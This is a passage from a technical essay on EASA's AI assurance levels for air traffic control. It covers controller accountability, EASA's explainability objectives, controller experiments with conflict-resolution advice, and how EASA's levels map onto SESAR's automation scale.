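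It would be unfair to hold a 3A controller accountable for clearances issued before an alert, because he or she had no right to change them. Accountability would more naturally fall on the service provider, which chose to run the system, and on the manufacturer if the fault lies in the design. After the alert, the controller has authority again, but over a situation that the system created.

Handovers at level 3A could follow the same rule as shift changes, where the relieving controller gets a briefing and becomes responsible on accepting the position. The provider would then remain accountable between the alert and the controller's acceptance, and the system would have to keep separating the traffic in the meantime. This would give providers a strong reason to insist on early alerts. The rule would not work if the system handed over automatically after, for example, 30 seconds, because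 the controller would become accountable without having understood the traffic.

At level 3B there is no controller to blame, so organisations have to be accountable. Accountability may be clearer here than at level 3A, where a person is present but has little control.

### Level 3 in European air traffic services

No air traffic service in Europe is known to have received or applied for Level 3 approval. In its September 2026 paper, EASA says that AI in air traffic management currently assists controllers, and it mentions more advanced automation only for the longer term.

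*Industrial Research & Validation for Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, listed in the EU's research database CORDIS, is a call for projects on AI applications that support the transition to level 4 on SESAR's own automation scale. Such a call funds development and testing, and does not propose a service for approval.

EASA's software assurance limits are a further obstacle. A system that separates all the traffic in a sector would almost certainly need SWAL 1 or 2, which Issue 02 rules out for learned components. The first Level 3 approval is therefore more likely to be for a minor task, such as telling crews which radio frequency to use next. If that system failed, the pilot would ask the controller for the frequency.

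## What each level requires the system to explain

In Issue 02, EASA defines explainability as the capability to provide "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application produces its results, with the right amount of detail and at the right time. An explanation is one instance of that information, such as a line of text beside an advised turn. A controller deciding whether to veto a clearance needs different information about how the system works than an investigator who later asks why the system sent it.

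EASA divides explainability by audience. Operational explainability is for end users, who in a control centre are the controller and the room supervisor. They want to anticipate what the system will do and understand what it has done. Development and post-operations explainability is for the engineers who build and maintain the system, the authorities that approve it and the safety investigators. These groups want to know how inputs lead to outputs, where the model performs poorly and whether its training data have biased it.

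A list of the neurons that a conflict activated might help an engineer find a fault but would not help a controller decide whether to turn an aircraft.

### Explanations for engineers, authorities and investigators

Issue 02 has 19 explainability objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-19, and the first nine concern this technical audience. Under EXP-01 and EXP-02, the applicant lists everyone other than end users who needs explanations and works out what each one needs. At a minimum, explanations should clarify the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias and help show that the model has no unintended behaviour.

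Under EXP-03, the developer is to identify the methods that will meet these needs. Some methods describe the model as a whole, for example by finding the inputs that most strongly activate part of a neural network. Others explain a single output. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced the result, and local approximation fits a simpler model to the behaviour of the complex one around a particular case. EASA took these examples from a computer vision project with the company Daedalean and calls them illustrative. A conflict tool works with flight plans and radar tracks, so its developer would have to adapt these methods or find others.

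Under EXP-04, the system must be able to give a level of confidence in the learned part's output. The climbing airliner in the Level 1 example needs to climb at 1,333 feet per minute or more to clear the other aircraft. A prediction of 1,500 looks sufficient, but if the model is often wrong by 200 feet per minute, the aircraft may climb at only 1,300 and end up 100 feet too low. A controller who saw that margin of error would probably not let the climb continue.

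EXP-05 to EXP-07 require the system to monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within specified limits. The input limits are those of the operational design domain, the conditions for which the developer designed the learned part. EASA wants the monitor to check both the range of the inputs and their distribution. Checking each value separately would miss a rare combination, such as the heavy aircraft on hot days in the earlier example. EXP-08 adds the results of all three checks to the system's recorded data, and EXP-09 covers the recording itself.

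EASA treats learning assurance, the evidence about the data and training, as a prerequisite for explainability. It says explainability is "impractical" without confidence in the model's performance, but it acknowledges that learning assurance may not make the inner design of a complex neural network transparent enough.

### Explanations for the controller

The other ten objectives concern end users. The applicant first decides what explanation is needed for each output relevant to the controller's tasks (EXP-10). The explanation must be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11). It must also be relevant, meaning the controller can use it to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate (EXP-12).

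**Level of detail.** Under EXP-13, the detail in an explanation should depend on the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust in the system. A long explanation may improve understanding but takes effort to absorb, and a very short one may confuse the user. If the system offers settings for the level of detail, EXP-14 lets users choose their own. EASA also allows the designer to set a default level, or the system to adapt the level to the context within limits fixed in the design.

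EASA advises designers to adjust the detail of explanations to the user's trust, reasoning that users who trust a system may accept less detail, while distrustful ones may ask for more. This could backfire, because the controllers who are least likely to check the system would get the shortest explanations. Another objective in Issue 02, ET-02, is that the system should bear no risk of creating over-reliance.

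EXP-15 requires the applicant to define when explanations will be available, and EXP-16 lets the user request one or ask for more detail. Users also learn in training how the system works, and can later use that knowledge to interpret its behaviour for themselves. EASA calls what they learn "latent explainability".

During operations, an explanation can come before, during or after the decision. If an action will affect the operation, the user should know about it beforehand. EASA's example is a system that lowers an aircraft's landing gear, which changes how the aircraft flies. The more an explanation concerns short-term tactics, the more EASA wants it to come before the action. But EASA also says that users in a time-critical situation neither need nor would benefit from a real-time explanation. Resolving a conflict two minutes ahead is both short-term and time-critical, so a designer could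 cite EASA to justify either explaining the action beforehand or giving no real-time explanation.

**Reliability.** Under EXP-17, the applicant should ensure that each explanation is valid. This is the only one of the ten objectives that guards against an explanation that is clear, relevant and well timed but wrong. It is also one of the least detailed, since EASA does not define validity or suggest how to demonstrate it.

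EXP-18 requires training and instructions on what to do when the monitors report a problem. Under EXP-19, the user must be told about unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them. For example, if the wind data feeding a conflict tool stop updating, the controller should learn this before accepting the next turn the tool suggests.

### Which objectives apply at each level

EASA expects development and post-operations explainability to be necessary at every AI level and operational explainability from Level 1B upward. Applied to the numbered objectives, this gives:

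| Objectives | Subject | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 to EXP-03 | Who else needs explanations, what they need, and by what methods | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EXP-04 | Level of confidence in the output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EXP-05 to EXP-08 | Monitoring of inputs, outputs and confidence, and recording of the results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EXP-09 | Recording of operational data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
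| EXP-10 to EXP-13 | Need, clarity, relevance and level of detail | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EXP-14 | User's choice of detail | No | If the system offers settings | If the system offers settings | If the system offers settings |
| EXP-15 and EXP-16 | Timing and explanations on request | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EXP-17 | Validity of explanations | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EXP-18 and EXP-19 | Procedures and warnings for the controller | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

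EASA leaves some objectives in Issue 02 to the applicant's discretion at the lower assurance levels, which are the only ones now open to learned components. It expects the depth of development explainability to depend mainly on how serious a failure would be, and much less on the AI level.

The same objectives apply from 1B to 2B, but explanations serve different purposes at each level. At 1B they help the controller decide. At 2A the controller needs them in order to work with a system that does part of the job. At 2B they also support negotiation, since the controller and the system may propose different solutions. EASA expects a 3A user to need enough explanation to override the system, which is demanding when the controller has not been following the traffic. At 3B there is no end user and so no operational explanation, but engineers and investigators still need explanations.

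EASA considers new explanation objectives unnecessary at level 1A because a 1A system barely changes how people work, and existing human factors rules for interface design can cover it. Its example is CS 25.1302, which applies to the cockpits of large aeroplanes, but EASA acknowledges elsewhere in Issue 02 that air traffic management has no equivalent. Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which governs service providers, deals with fatigue, stress and rostering but does not require human factors work in equipment design. EASA instead refers applicants to SESAR's human performance assessment process and EUROCONTROL's human factors case.

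The climb-rate prediction is an example of this gap. The tool must be able to calculate its confidence under EXP-04 and detect unfamiliar inputs under EXP-05, but at Level 1A no AI-specific objective requires that the controller see either result. A provider could well decide to show them anyway, because every change to its system needs a safety assessment that covers the people involved.

### One advised turn, in seconds and after months

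The crossing airliners at flight level 350 can illustrate both kinds of explanation. A Level 1B tool advises the eastbound flight to turn right by five degrees and pass behind the northbound one. EASA lists six things that an explanation might contain. For this turn they could be:

| Content | For the advised turn | When it is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pass behind the northbound flight with nearly 7 miles between them | Before accepting |
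| Context | All traffic within 40 miles considered; thunderstorms not considered | Before accepting |
| Trade-offs | About half a mile of extra distance, against the fuel needed for a climb | When comparing options |
| Sources | Radar, current flight plans and the six o'clock wind forecast | On request |
| Usual reasoning | Safe options first, then the one with the least extra distance | In training |
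| Training history | Two years of traffic from this sector | In training |

The first two rows fit into about ten words: "Right 5 degrees, passes behind, 7 miles, weather not checked." At four words a second, a controller reads this in two or three seconds. The note on weather is the most valuable part because the turn takes the flight south, where there may be a storm that the tool has not checked for.

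Showing all six items on the screen might take 100 words, or 25 seconds of reading. With eight minutes left, the controller has time to do that once. The crossing conflict in the Level 2 example is more urgent. Each ten seconds of delay there reduces separation by about half a mile, so reading the full text would reduce it by about 1.2 miles.

Now suppose that the controller accepts the turn and, a few minutes later, the eastbound flight passes 4 miles from a third aircraft at the same level. An investigator who opens the case months afterwards has plenty of time to read, but can no longer see the situation that the tool was responding to. This is the purpose of EXP-09, which requires recorded data that can explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user. EASA distinguishes three uses of the data:

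| Who uses the data | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The service provider | To monitor safe use of the system as part of its safety management | How often controllers accept a turn within two seconds |
| The applicant for approval | To check that the system still performs as designed | Whether a new aircraft type is producing unfamiliar inputs |
| The official safety investigation | To reconstruct an accident or incident | What the tool and the controller each did before the 4-mile pass |

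For the first two uses, the data must show the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour, the inputs and outputs around it, and longer-term trends. For the third, investigators need the exact sequence of inputs and outputs, any unexpected behaviour, and the moments when communication or cooperation between user and system broke down. EASA notes that this may mean recording voice communications or even images of the workstation. It limits this use to official investigations, which aim to prevent accidents, not to establish individual responsibility.

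Recording must start no later than the system does and continue for as long as the system operates. A separate recorder can do this. Control centres, unlike aircraft, do not need memory that survives a crash. In both, the storage medium must hold data for "long periods" without power, though EASA does not say how long. The applicant must also supply tools and documentation for converting the data into a form that people can analyse.

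In the example, the recording might show that the third aircraft's new cleared level reached the tool 40 seconds after the tool had advised the turn. The tool had based its advice on the old level, which was 2,000 feet lower. Because a model with fixed parameters always gives the same output for the same input, the investigator can run the same version again with the correct level. If the advice changes to a climb, the late update probably explains the failure. If the tool still advises the turn, the fault is more likely to be in the model. This test needs an archived copy of the version that was in use, which Issue 02 covers separately under configuration management.

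The recording should also include the explanation the controller saw. EASA does not list it, but it presumably counts as part of the interaction with the user. If the screen showed "all traffic considered" before an incident when one aircraft's flight level was out of date, the explanation contributed to the incident.

### What the newer proposals change

NPA 2025-07 would put explainability into detailed specifications. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes its aim that AI systems be "both technically reliable and operationally understandable". EASA told Halldale that operational explainability should help operators understand a system's limitations and intervene safely. Organisations would also have to keep traceable records for oversight and investigations.

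120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a blog post for drone pilots, lists operational explainability, shared situation awareness and error management under DS.AI.170, a draft specification on human-centred design. It links the explainability requirement to Article 13 of the AI Act, on transparency, and gives the example of an air traffic assistant that suggests conflict resolutions and must explain its reasoning clearly.

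Issue 02 makes it an ethical objective to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system. A slide by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, shows that objective moving to explainability and over-reliance moving to human factors. Both changes make sense for air traffic control, where knowing that a prediction comes from a learned model is mainly useful as a clue to how it might fail.

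Proposed Issue 03 keeps the division between operational and development explainability, according to mefby. Its new Level 0 has no end user, so nobody needs an operational explanation. Delegated oversight at Level 3 fits less easily with EASA's definition in Issue 02, which is about informing "the human", because a separate program monitors the system and needs data rather than explanations. People would still need to find out afterwards why the program did or did not intervene.

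The techniques that Issue 03 brings into scope also differ in how easily they can be explained. A symbolic system can list the rules and facts from which it inferred a clearance, and that list is its actual reasoning. A large language model can write a fluent explanation of why it chose a turn, but that explanation is another output of the model and may not describe how it made the choice.

In September 2026, EASA described transparency and explainability to Asia-Pacific authorities as the information people need to understand a system's "intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs". The level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. Unlike the definition in Issue 02, this summary does not mention how the system produces its results. If EASA adopted it as a definition, the ten-word explanation of the turn would easily satisfy it, even though that explanation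 contains no information about the model.

### Two experiments with controllers

Two SESAR research projects, MAHALO and ARTIMATION, tested explanations for advice on resolving conflicts. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) summarises both projects and draws design guidelines from them.

MAHALO asked whether AI should imitate a controller's own way of working or be easy to understand. The team built a learning system for detecting and resolving conflicts and tested it with 36 controllers in two European countries. In a first phase, it recorded how each of them solved conflicts and used the recordings to train the system. In the main trials, it varied two things:

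| What the team varied | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the advice | The controller's own style | The average style of the group | An optimised solution |
| Presentation of the advice | A simple line showing the new direction | A more detailed diagram | The diagram with text |

The team measured the controllers' behaviour and performance and asked them about their workload and opinions. The source of the advice had a significant effect. Controllers responded more positively when the advice matched the separation distance they usually aimed for. Some controllers rejected valid solutions only because they would have solved the conflict differently.

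The presentation had no significant effect by itself, but it interacted with the source of the advice. Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that the benefits were greatest when the advice matched the controller's style and came with little explanation. One plausible reason is that people don't need an explanation when a system recommends what they were about to do anyway.

ARTIMATION compared different kinds of explanation more directly. Eleven professional controllers and ten students spent an hour resolving conflicts in a simple simulation. The tool presented its advice in three ways:

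- a "black box" display with only the chosen solution
- a heat map showing the density of possible solutions
- a "storytelling" display that used the data to explain the solution as a narrative

The researchers observed the participants, gave them questionnaires, took neurophysiological measurements and interviewed them afterwards. The professionals were less optimistic than the students about whether the visualisations would improve performance. Participants thought greater transparency was more useful for planning and other tasks with less time pressure.

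Cocchioni and colleagues, who worked on the projects they summarise, report the direction of the effects but not their size. With 36 participants, MAHALO could easily have missed a modest benefit from the diagrams, so its result does not show that explanations make no difference. ARTIMATION's sample was even smaller, and nearly half of its participants were students.

The guidelines follow the evidence fairly closely, recommending explanations for tasks without time pressure and for cases where the controller disagrees with the system or does not understand the situation well. They also recommend giving advice before the controller has decided what to do. The team presented the guidelines to EASA experts. According to Cocchioni and colleagues, the guidelines added practical detail to EASA's explainability block from the users' point of view.

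### Explanation and warranted trust

EASA has long linked explanation to trust. In Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, François Triboulet, an EASA expert who later reviewed Issue 02, calls explainability "paramount for the acceptability of AI in aviation" and says it is meant to maintain the trust of everyone involved. Issue 02 more cautiously describes explanation as one of several influences on trust, along with the user's experience and the system's maturity and predictability. It adds that an explanation that reveals a malfunction will not increase trust.

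That last case shows why trust is the wrong thing to maximise. Trust is warranted if the controller accepts good advice and rejects bad advice. Suppose that controllers accept 90% of good advisories and 60% of bad ones without explanations, and 95% and 80% with them. Both rates have risen, and a survey would probably show more trust. But the controllers have become worse at telling good advice from bad, because the gap between the rates has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 15.

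The reported MAHALO and ARTIMATION results show how controllers responded to advice and what they thought of the displays, but not how often they caught a wrong advisory. An experiment would have to include some bad advice and compare how often controllers rejected it with each type of explanation. Without such a test, the claim that explanations lead to warranted trust is reasonable but unproven for conflict resolution.

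One objection to the claim is workload. If a controller receives 30 advisories an hour and spends 20 seconds reading each explanation, that takes ten minutes. Cocchioni and colleagues note that controllers under time pressure generally want any workable solution and may not want to examine the reasons for it. They then consider the resulting separation distance enough information. EASA's objectives can accommodate this through short explanations, with details on request.

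A more serious objection is that an explanation can be persuasive without being true. Suppose the model learned to turn eastbound flights to the right because past controllers had to avoid a military area to the north that has since closed. An explanation method that looks for plausible reasons after the event might report that the right turn adds the least distance. This may be correct for that turn, so the controller accepts it and gradually comes to believe that the tool minimises distance. That belief will be wrong the next time a left turn would have been shorter.

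EXP-17 should prevent this, but it does not specify what an explanation has to be valid about. An explanation can be true of the model, giving the factors that actually produced the advice, or true of the traffic, correctly stating that the turn will leave nearly 7 miles between the aircraft. MAHALO's diagrams were mainly of the second type. They showed the constraints on the conflict and the possible solutions rather than how the model worked, and controllers liked them partly because they could use the diagrams to find their own solutions.

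For a controller, an explanation of the traffic is usually better than an explanation of the model. The controller can check it against the radar screen and use it to judge the turn, even if the model chose the turn for a bad reason. It meets EASA's test of relevance in EXP-12, although it does not strictly fit the definition of explainability because it does not describe how the system produced its result. An engineer needs an explanation that is true of the model, because only that will reveal a fault such as the model still avoiding a military area that no longer exists.

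A controller can trust the tool too readily even when its explanation of the traffic is accurate. The diagram shows only what the tool took into account, and a controller who sees a clear path on it may forget to look for what is missing, such as the storm. The short note "weather not checked" may therefore be more useful for judging how far to trust the tool than a detailed account of why it chose the turn.

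### Performance in place of explanation

A tool that has worked well in testing may not need to explain its outputs at all. Cocchioni and colleagues come close to this position when they write that transparency is "not necessarily required" as long as the system is effective. Similarly, controllers use radar without needing a justification for each position it shows.

An American case supports the argument. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe a Collins Aerospace tool that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It uses a small neural network instead of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training, and test results. Collins and the FAA agreed on a way to show compliance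 based on this evidence. The paper's list of evidence does not include explanations of individual recommendations.

The case was unusually easy, however. Collins chose a function whose failure would have minor consequences, and the pilot can always ignore the recommendation. The network also replaces an existing algorithm, so engineers can calculate the right answer for any test case and compare the network's output with it. A tool that resolves conflicts between aircraft has no single right answer to check against, because several solutions may be acceptable and controllers disagree about which is best.

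Proving performance also takes a lot of evidence when failures must be rare. If a tool gives unsafe advice with probability p, the chance that it gives none in n independent test cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops below 5% when n reaches about 3/p. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one advisory in 100,000 is unsafe, a developer therefore needs about 300,000 cases, all of them safe. At 500 advisories a day, this would take 600 days of trial operation. Simulation is faster, but its results are only as reliable as the simulated traffic is realistic. If procedures or traffic patterns change, the old cases no longer represent the work.

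Even if a tool's average reliability is proven, the controller cannot use it to determine whether a particular turn is safe. A tool that is right 99,999 times in 100,000 may be wrong today because a flight plan arrived late. The controller therefore needs something to check the tool's output against, unless the tool is so reliable that checking is pointless. In that case, the controller's decision is a formality, and Level 1B describes the operation badly.

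EASA already sometimes accepts performance in place of explanation. At Level 1A, it requires no AI-specific explanation for the user. The spacing tool for final approach is Level 1B, but controllers cannot judge the distance it displays, so safety depends on the calculation and its buffers. EASA's AI safety risk mitigation block also lets developers use extra safety measures to cover the risk from what they cannot explain. For the advised turn, a conventional conflict detector could verify that each proposal would keep the aircraft at least 5 miles from all known traffic. The controller would then need less explanation from the learned model, although the detector could be using the same out-of-date flight plans.

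The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude many deep neural networks however well they performed. The association has a good argument about failures. If a tool works in 300,000 cases and fails in the next one, its test results do not explain why, and engineers who cannot find the cause cannot be sure they have fixed it.

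The tool's performance record could therefore replace much of what a controller would otherwise have to read about the model's reasoning, particularly when time is short. It cannot replace a warning that the tool has left the conditions in which it was tested, because the record does not apply there. It also cannot replace the recordings, which may be the only way to find out that the third aircraft's level was 40 seconds out of date.

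## SESAR's automation levels compared with EASA's AI levels

Developers of air traffic control tools in Europe have to deal with SESAR's automation levels as well as EASA's AI levels. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025), Europe's plan for modernising air traffic management by 2045, describes automation on a scale from 0 to 4 and pairs each level with an EASA level. The pairs work well for typical tools, but a tool near the boundary between two levels can get one EASA level when classified directly and another when its SESAR level is converted.

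### From a design matrix to a single scale

SESAR's original scheme, the Levels of Automation Taxonomy, was much more detailed. A human factors project in the first SESAR programme developed it to help specialists choose a suitable degree of automation for a tool. IFATCA later criticised the taxonomy. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2011), the project looked for automation problems that could become "show-stoppers" for SESAR's plans. The project made no direct contribution to the Master Plan.

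The taxonomy is a matrix with a column for each of the four functions in the 2000 model behind EASA's table: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. According to Save (2014), in *Not all or nothing, not all the same*, the team based it partly on theory and partly on 26 examples of automated functions in aircraft and control centres. Every column starts with a manual level 0. Above that, there are five levels each for acquiring and analysing information, six for deciding and eight for acting. In principle this allows 6 × 6 × 7 × 9 = 2,268 combinations, though many would make no practical sense.

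Separate columns are useful when a system automates the decision but not the action. The airborne collision avoidance system TCAS, for example, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Normally the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand, but Airbus developed a version in which the autopilot flies it. Both versions are at level C4 for deciding, but for acting the manual version is at D2 and the Airbus version at D6. The Airbus version is still below the top of the matrix because the crew has to monitor the manoeuvre and can take over.

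Save also describes a case where controllers were better off with less automation. Some conflict detectors check for conflicts only when the controller asks, and others raise an alert automatically. The automatic detectors gave better support in simple airspace, but where many aircraft were climbing and descending, trajectory predictions were less accurate and they produced too many nuisance alerts.

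The other example is a tool that helps controllers sequence arriving flights. One version displayed "G" beside a flight that had to gain at least two minutes, or "LL" beside one that had to lose at least six. A second version gave the exact ground speed and the time to start the descent. Controllers preferred the first version because they could choose how to gain or lose the time. Terrain and airspace restrictions at SESAR's test site often ruled out the ideal descent, and a controller who could not follow the second version's advice exactly had to ignore the tool.

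The 2020 edition of the Master Plan replaced the separate levels for each of the four functions with a single scale of five levels. Level 5, the highest, was full automation with no human involvement. The 2025 edition also has five levels, but they run from 0 to 4.

### The 2025 levels and their EASA counterparts

Each level in the 2025 edition has a definition, a degree of human authority and an EASA level that applies if the automation uses AI. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, the appendix that contains the scale, also names the human's role at every level except 0.

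| SESAR level | What the automation does | What the human does | Human's role | Human's authority | EASA level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Low automation | Gathers, exchanges and analyses information | Takes and implements every decision | None named | Full | 1A |
| 1 Decision support | Shows the range of solutions or several options | Chooses and implements | Enhanced decision-maker | Full | 1B |
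| 2 Resolution support | Proposes the best solution and implements what the human decides, "when due and if safe" | Validates the solution or finds another | Director | Full | 2A |
| 3 Conditional automation | Selects and implements the best solution | Supervises, and overrides or improves decisions | Supervisor | Partial | 2B |
| 4 Confined automation | Decides and acts "silently" within a predefined scope | Supervises if the system asks | Safeguarder | Limited | 3A |

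The column on authority matches EASA's table. SESAR's definitions of levels 2 to 4 end by placing the automation under "direction", "human supervision" and "human safeguarding", similar to EASA's terms "directed", "supervised" and "safeguarded". The similarity is intentional, as the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Why this update and what are the key changes?* presents the 2025 edition as aligning SESAR's automation strategy with EASA's AI roadmap.

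The lowest levels of the two scales could soon be confused. According to mefby, EASA's proposed Level 0, for AI without an end user, is also called "low automation", but SESAR level 0 corresponds to EASA level 1A, where the controller uses the information directly. If EASA keeps the proposed level, a project that reports a "level 0" tool will have to specify which scale it is using.

### Different purposes

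The two scales use similar words for different jobs:

| | EASA level | SESAR level |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Systems with a machine-learning component under Issue 02; other AI techniques under Proposed Issue 03 | Any automation |
| Describes | One system | A way of working, or European air traffic management as a whole |
| Can change during operation | No | Yes |
| Main use | Helps determine which assurance objectives apply | Sets a target for what future systems should be able to do |
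| Top of the scale | Nobody involved | A person who supervises on request |

The third row matters most in daily operation. In the earlier storm example, a system that runs a whole sector reaches the edge of its operational domain at 2:20. If the storms clear by 4:00, the sector is at SESAR level 4 until 2:20, at level 3 or lower until 4:00, and then at level 4 again, while the system's EASA level is 3A all day.

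A fixed classification suits assurance, but it doesn't show how the controller's job changes. Between 2:20 and 4:00, the controller and the system work together much as they would at EASA level 2B, and they need the shared situational awareness that EASA requires at that level. A developer who thinks of the system only as level 3A could neglect to design for that shared awareness.

Two flights in the same sector can also be at different SESAR levels, because at level 3 the controller decides which aircraft the automation guides and which to handle personally.

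Automation levels can also be an input to assurance. In *HUCAN*, a paper on a SESAR project about certification, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues describe a method that starts by establishing a design's level of automation, its maturity, the areas in which it has to perform well and the certification objectives that apply. The method covers advanced automation with or without AI, so a conventional tool that takes over much of a controller's work would get a close examination that EASA's AI levels alone would not trigger.

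### Where the pairs fit loosely

Judged only by the human's role, SESAR level 2 looks more like EASA level 1B than 2A. The human, called the director, evaluates a solution calculated by the automation, improves it if necessary and "has the final say", much as the pilot does in EASA's radio-frequency example of level 1B. The pairing with 2A makes sense only because, in the full definition of SESAR level 2, the automation also carries out the decision.

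The definition gives the automation some discretion too. If the controller approves a turn eight minutes before a conflict, the tool may send the clearance three minutes later, or withhold it if changed traffic has made the turn unsafe. Withholding it could prevent an accident, but a controller who believes the clearance has been sent may stop watching the two aircraft, and the definition does not require the tool to report that it has withheld a clearance. EASA's requirement that the user can intervene in every action helps only if the controller knows what the tool is doing.

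A tool that displays a single turn for the controller to issue by radio has no obvious place on the SESAR scale. It offers one solution, as at level 2, but the controller carries it out, as at level 1. On EASA's scale, it is clearly 1B. The arrival tool that displayed an exact speed raises the same problem, as does TCAS when the pilot flies the manoeuvre. The old matrix could describe all of them because it rated deciding and acting separately. On the single scale, level 1 is probably the better choice, because a person must still perform the action.

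The two scales also differ in how they separate systems that need approval from systems that act unless someone stops them. A SESAR level 2 tool waits for the controller to validate its proposal or choose something else. EASA's level 2A includes such tools, but also systems that make the choice themselves.

The tool that sends a turn instruction after ten seconds unless the controller presses "cancel" can be classified differently under the two schemes. The controller's silence is not validation, so the tool belongs at SESAR level 3, which the Master Plan's table matches to EASA level 2B. EASA's rule for doubtful cases also gives 2B. In a quiet sector with a much longer display time, however, the case might not be doubtful, and the tool would then be EASA level 2A despite the table.

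SESAR level 3 requires only that the automation selects and implements solutions while a person supervises. EASA's objectives on teaming apply mainly at level 2B, so the difference between the two levels matters in practice.

The system from the Level 2 example that handles whichever flights the controller assigns to it is almost exactly the example in the Master Plan. It is clearly at SESAR level 3, but under EASA's definitions it falls somewhere between 2A and 2B. The Master Plan's table matches SESAR level 3 with 2B by authority and disregards what EASA requires of a 2B system as a teammate. A developer who relies on the table may build a system that only follows assignments and discover late that a 2B system is supposed to be the controller's partner.

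Unlike EASA's definition of level 3A, SESAR's definition of level 4 does not tie human intervention to an alert. Any intervention returns the system to SESAR's level 3, which implies that the controller may step in at any time. This gives the controller more authority than EASA's phrase "limited upon alerting" suggests, since a strict reading of that phrase would allow intervention only after an alert.

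The system's response at the edge of its scope is harder to justify. If a situation becomes too complex for the automation, the system prompts the human to "supervise its operation". This is SESAR level 3, where the automation still selects and implements the solutions. The controller would then supervise decisions the automation makes in conditions it has just classified as too complex for it.

The arrangement can work if the system has two scopes. A developer might show that the system is safe without supervision when there are storms on one route, and safe with supervision when there are storms on two. The developer would need evidence for both scopes, and the system would have to detect which one applies. Beyond the second scope, the system should drop straight to level 2 or lower. The description of the safeguarder's role allows for this by referring to "level 3 or lower", but the definition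 in the table mentions only level 3. Whichever level the system drops to, the controller first needs time to take in the traffic.

### The conflict tool on both scales

The six versions of the conflict tool were designed around EASA's definitions. The Master Plan does not classify them, so the SESAR levels below are derived from its definitions:

| Version of the tool | EASA level | SESAR level |
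|---|---|---|
| Highlights the two aircraft and their predicted distance | 1A | 0 |
| Lists the turn and the climb; the controller gives the clearance by voice | 1B | 1 |
| Sends the turn that the controller selects | 2A | 2, or 1 with execution support |
| Divides the conflicts with the controller and sends its own clearances | 2B | 3 |
| Runs the sector and alerts the controller if it cannot solve a problem | 3A | 4 |
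| Runs the sector with no controller | 3B | None |

The third version's SESAR level is uncertain because level 1 allows "execution support" without defining it. The term surely covers a tool that fills in a data link message for the controller to send, and it could also cover one that sends the message itself after one click. However, the third version also updates the planned route and checks that the aircraft is turning, so level 2 fits better. The EASA scale has a similar problem between 1B and 2A.

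The sixth version would have been level 5 on the 2020 scale, the level with no operator. SESAR dropped that level, which is the one IFATCA objects to most.

Some of the ambition behind it remains. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Key transformation levers*, the future system will be fully automated in certain phases of flight and able to handle normal and abnormal situations. The better a system copes with abnormal situations, the less often it needs human help, so a safeguarder might go for months without a request. In practice, the operation would then be close to EASA level 3B. EASA would still classify it as 3A, because its test is whether an end user is present. Neither scale specifies how often that person must practise.

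### Automation without AI

A rule-based tool can reach the top of the SESAR scale without having an EASA level. The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects that simple tasks and situations can be highly automated without AI and that more complex ones will need it. If engineers built the fifth version of the conflict tool entirely from equations and hand-written rules, it would still be at SESAR level 4, because it would do the same work and leave the same role to the controller. Issue 02 would not apply to it, so neither would EASA's AI-specific objectives on explanations and human factors.

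The difference makes sense for checking the software, since hand-written rules do not need learning assurance. But taking over 12 aircraft in four minutes is equally hard for the controller with either kind of tool. When the tool is conventional, other assessments have to address that problem.

Proposed Issue 03 would extend EASA's scale to symbolic AI. A tool that uses a reasoning engine to apply the sector's rules from a knowledge base could then be EASA level 3A, while a tool with the same rules written as ordinary code would stay outside the scale. Both tools would be SESAR level 4.

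In SESAR's plans for 2045, machine learning works alongside conventional algorithms to predict trajectories and support conflict detection and resolution, while "symbolic rule-based AI systems" help with complex decisions. Under Issue 02 alone, a developer could present the machine-learning predictor in such a system as a separate EASA level 1A component of a SESAR level 4 operation. This would be much harder to defend once symbolic AI is in scope, because the part that makes the decisions would also count as AI.

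### What the dates imply

The Master Plan sets automation milestones for three years. EASA's 2023 roadmap contains its own forecast of when AI would reach each of its main levels:

| Year | SESAR's target for European air traffic management | Corresponding EASA level if the automation uses AI | EASA's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Level 0, with AI introduced progressively | 1A | Level 1 from around 2025 |
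| 2035 | Level 2 | 2A | Level 2 around 2035 |
| 2045 | Level 4 in certain phases of flight, lower levels outside the predefined scope | 3A | Level 3 in steps between 2035 and 2050 |

The dates agree fairly well, but SESAR's targets do not commit anyone to obtaining an EASA level by a given year. A provider could reach SESAR level 2 with conventional software, and EASA could approve a 2A tool for one control centre long before Europe as a whole reached SESAR level 2.

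SESAR's targets are better read as the level that is normal across Europe, with some centres ahead. If SESAR went by the highest level in use, as EASA does for a single system, Europe could hardly still be at level 0 in 2030. EUROCONTROL's spacing tool for final approach is EASA level 1B, which corresponds to SESAR level 1, and the Master Plan's description of 2025 already includes limited support from conflict detection and resolution tools. The plan does not specify how many centres, or which of their tasks, would have to reach level 2 for the 2035 target to be met.

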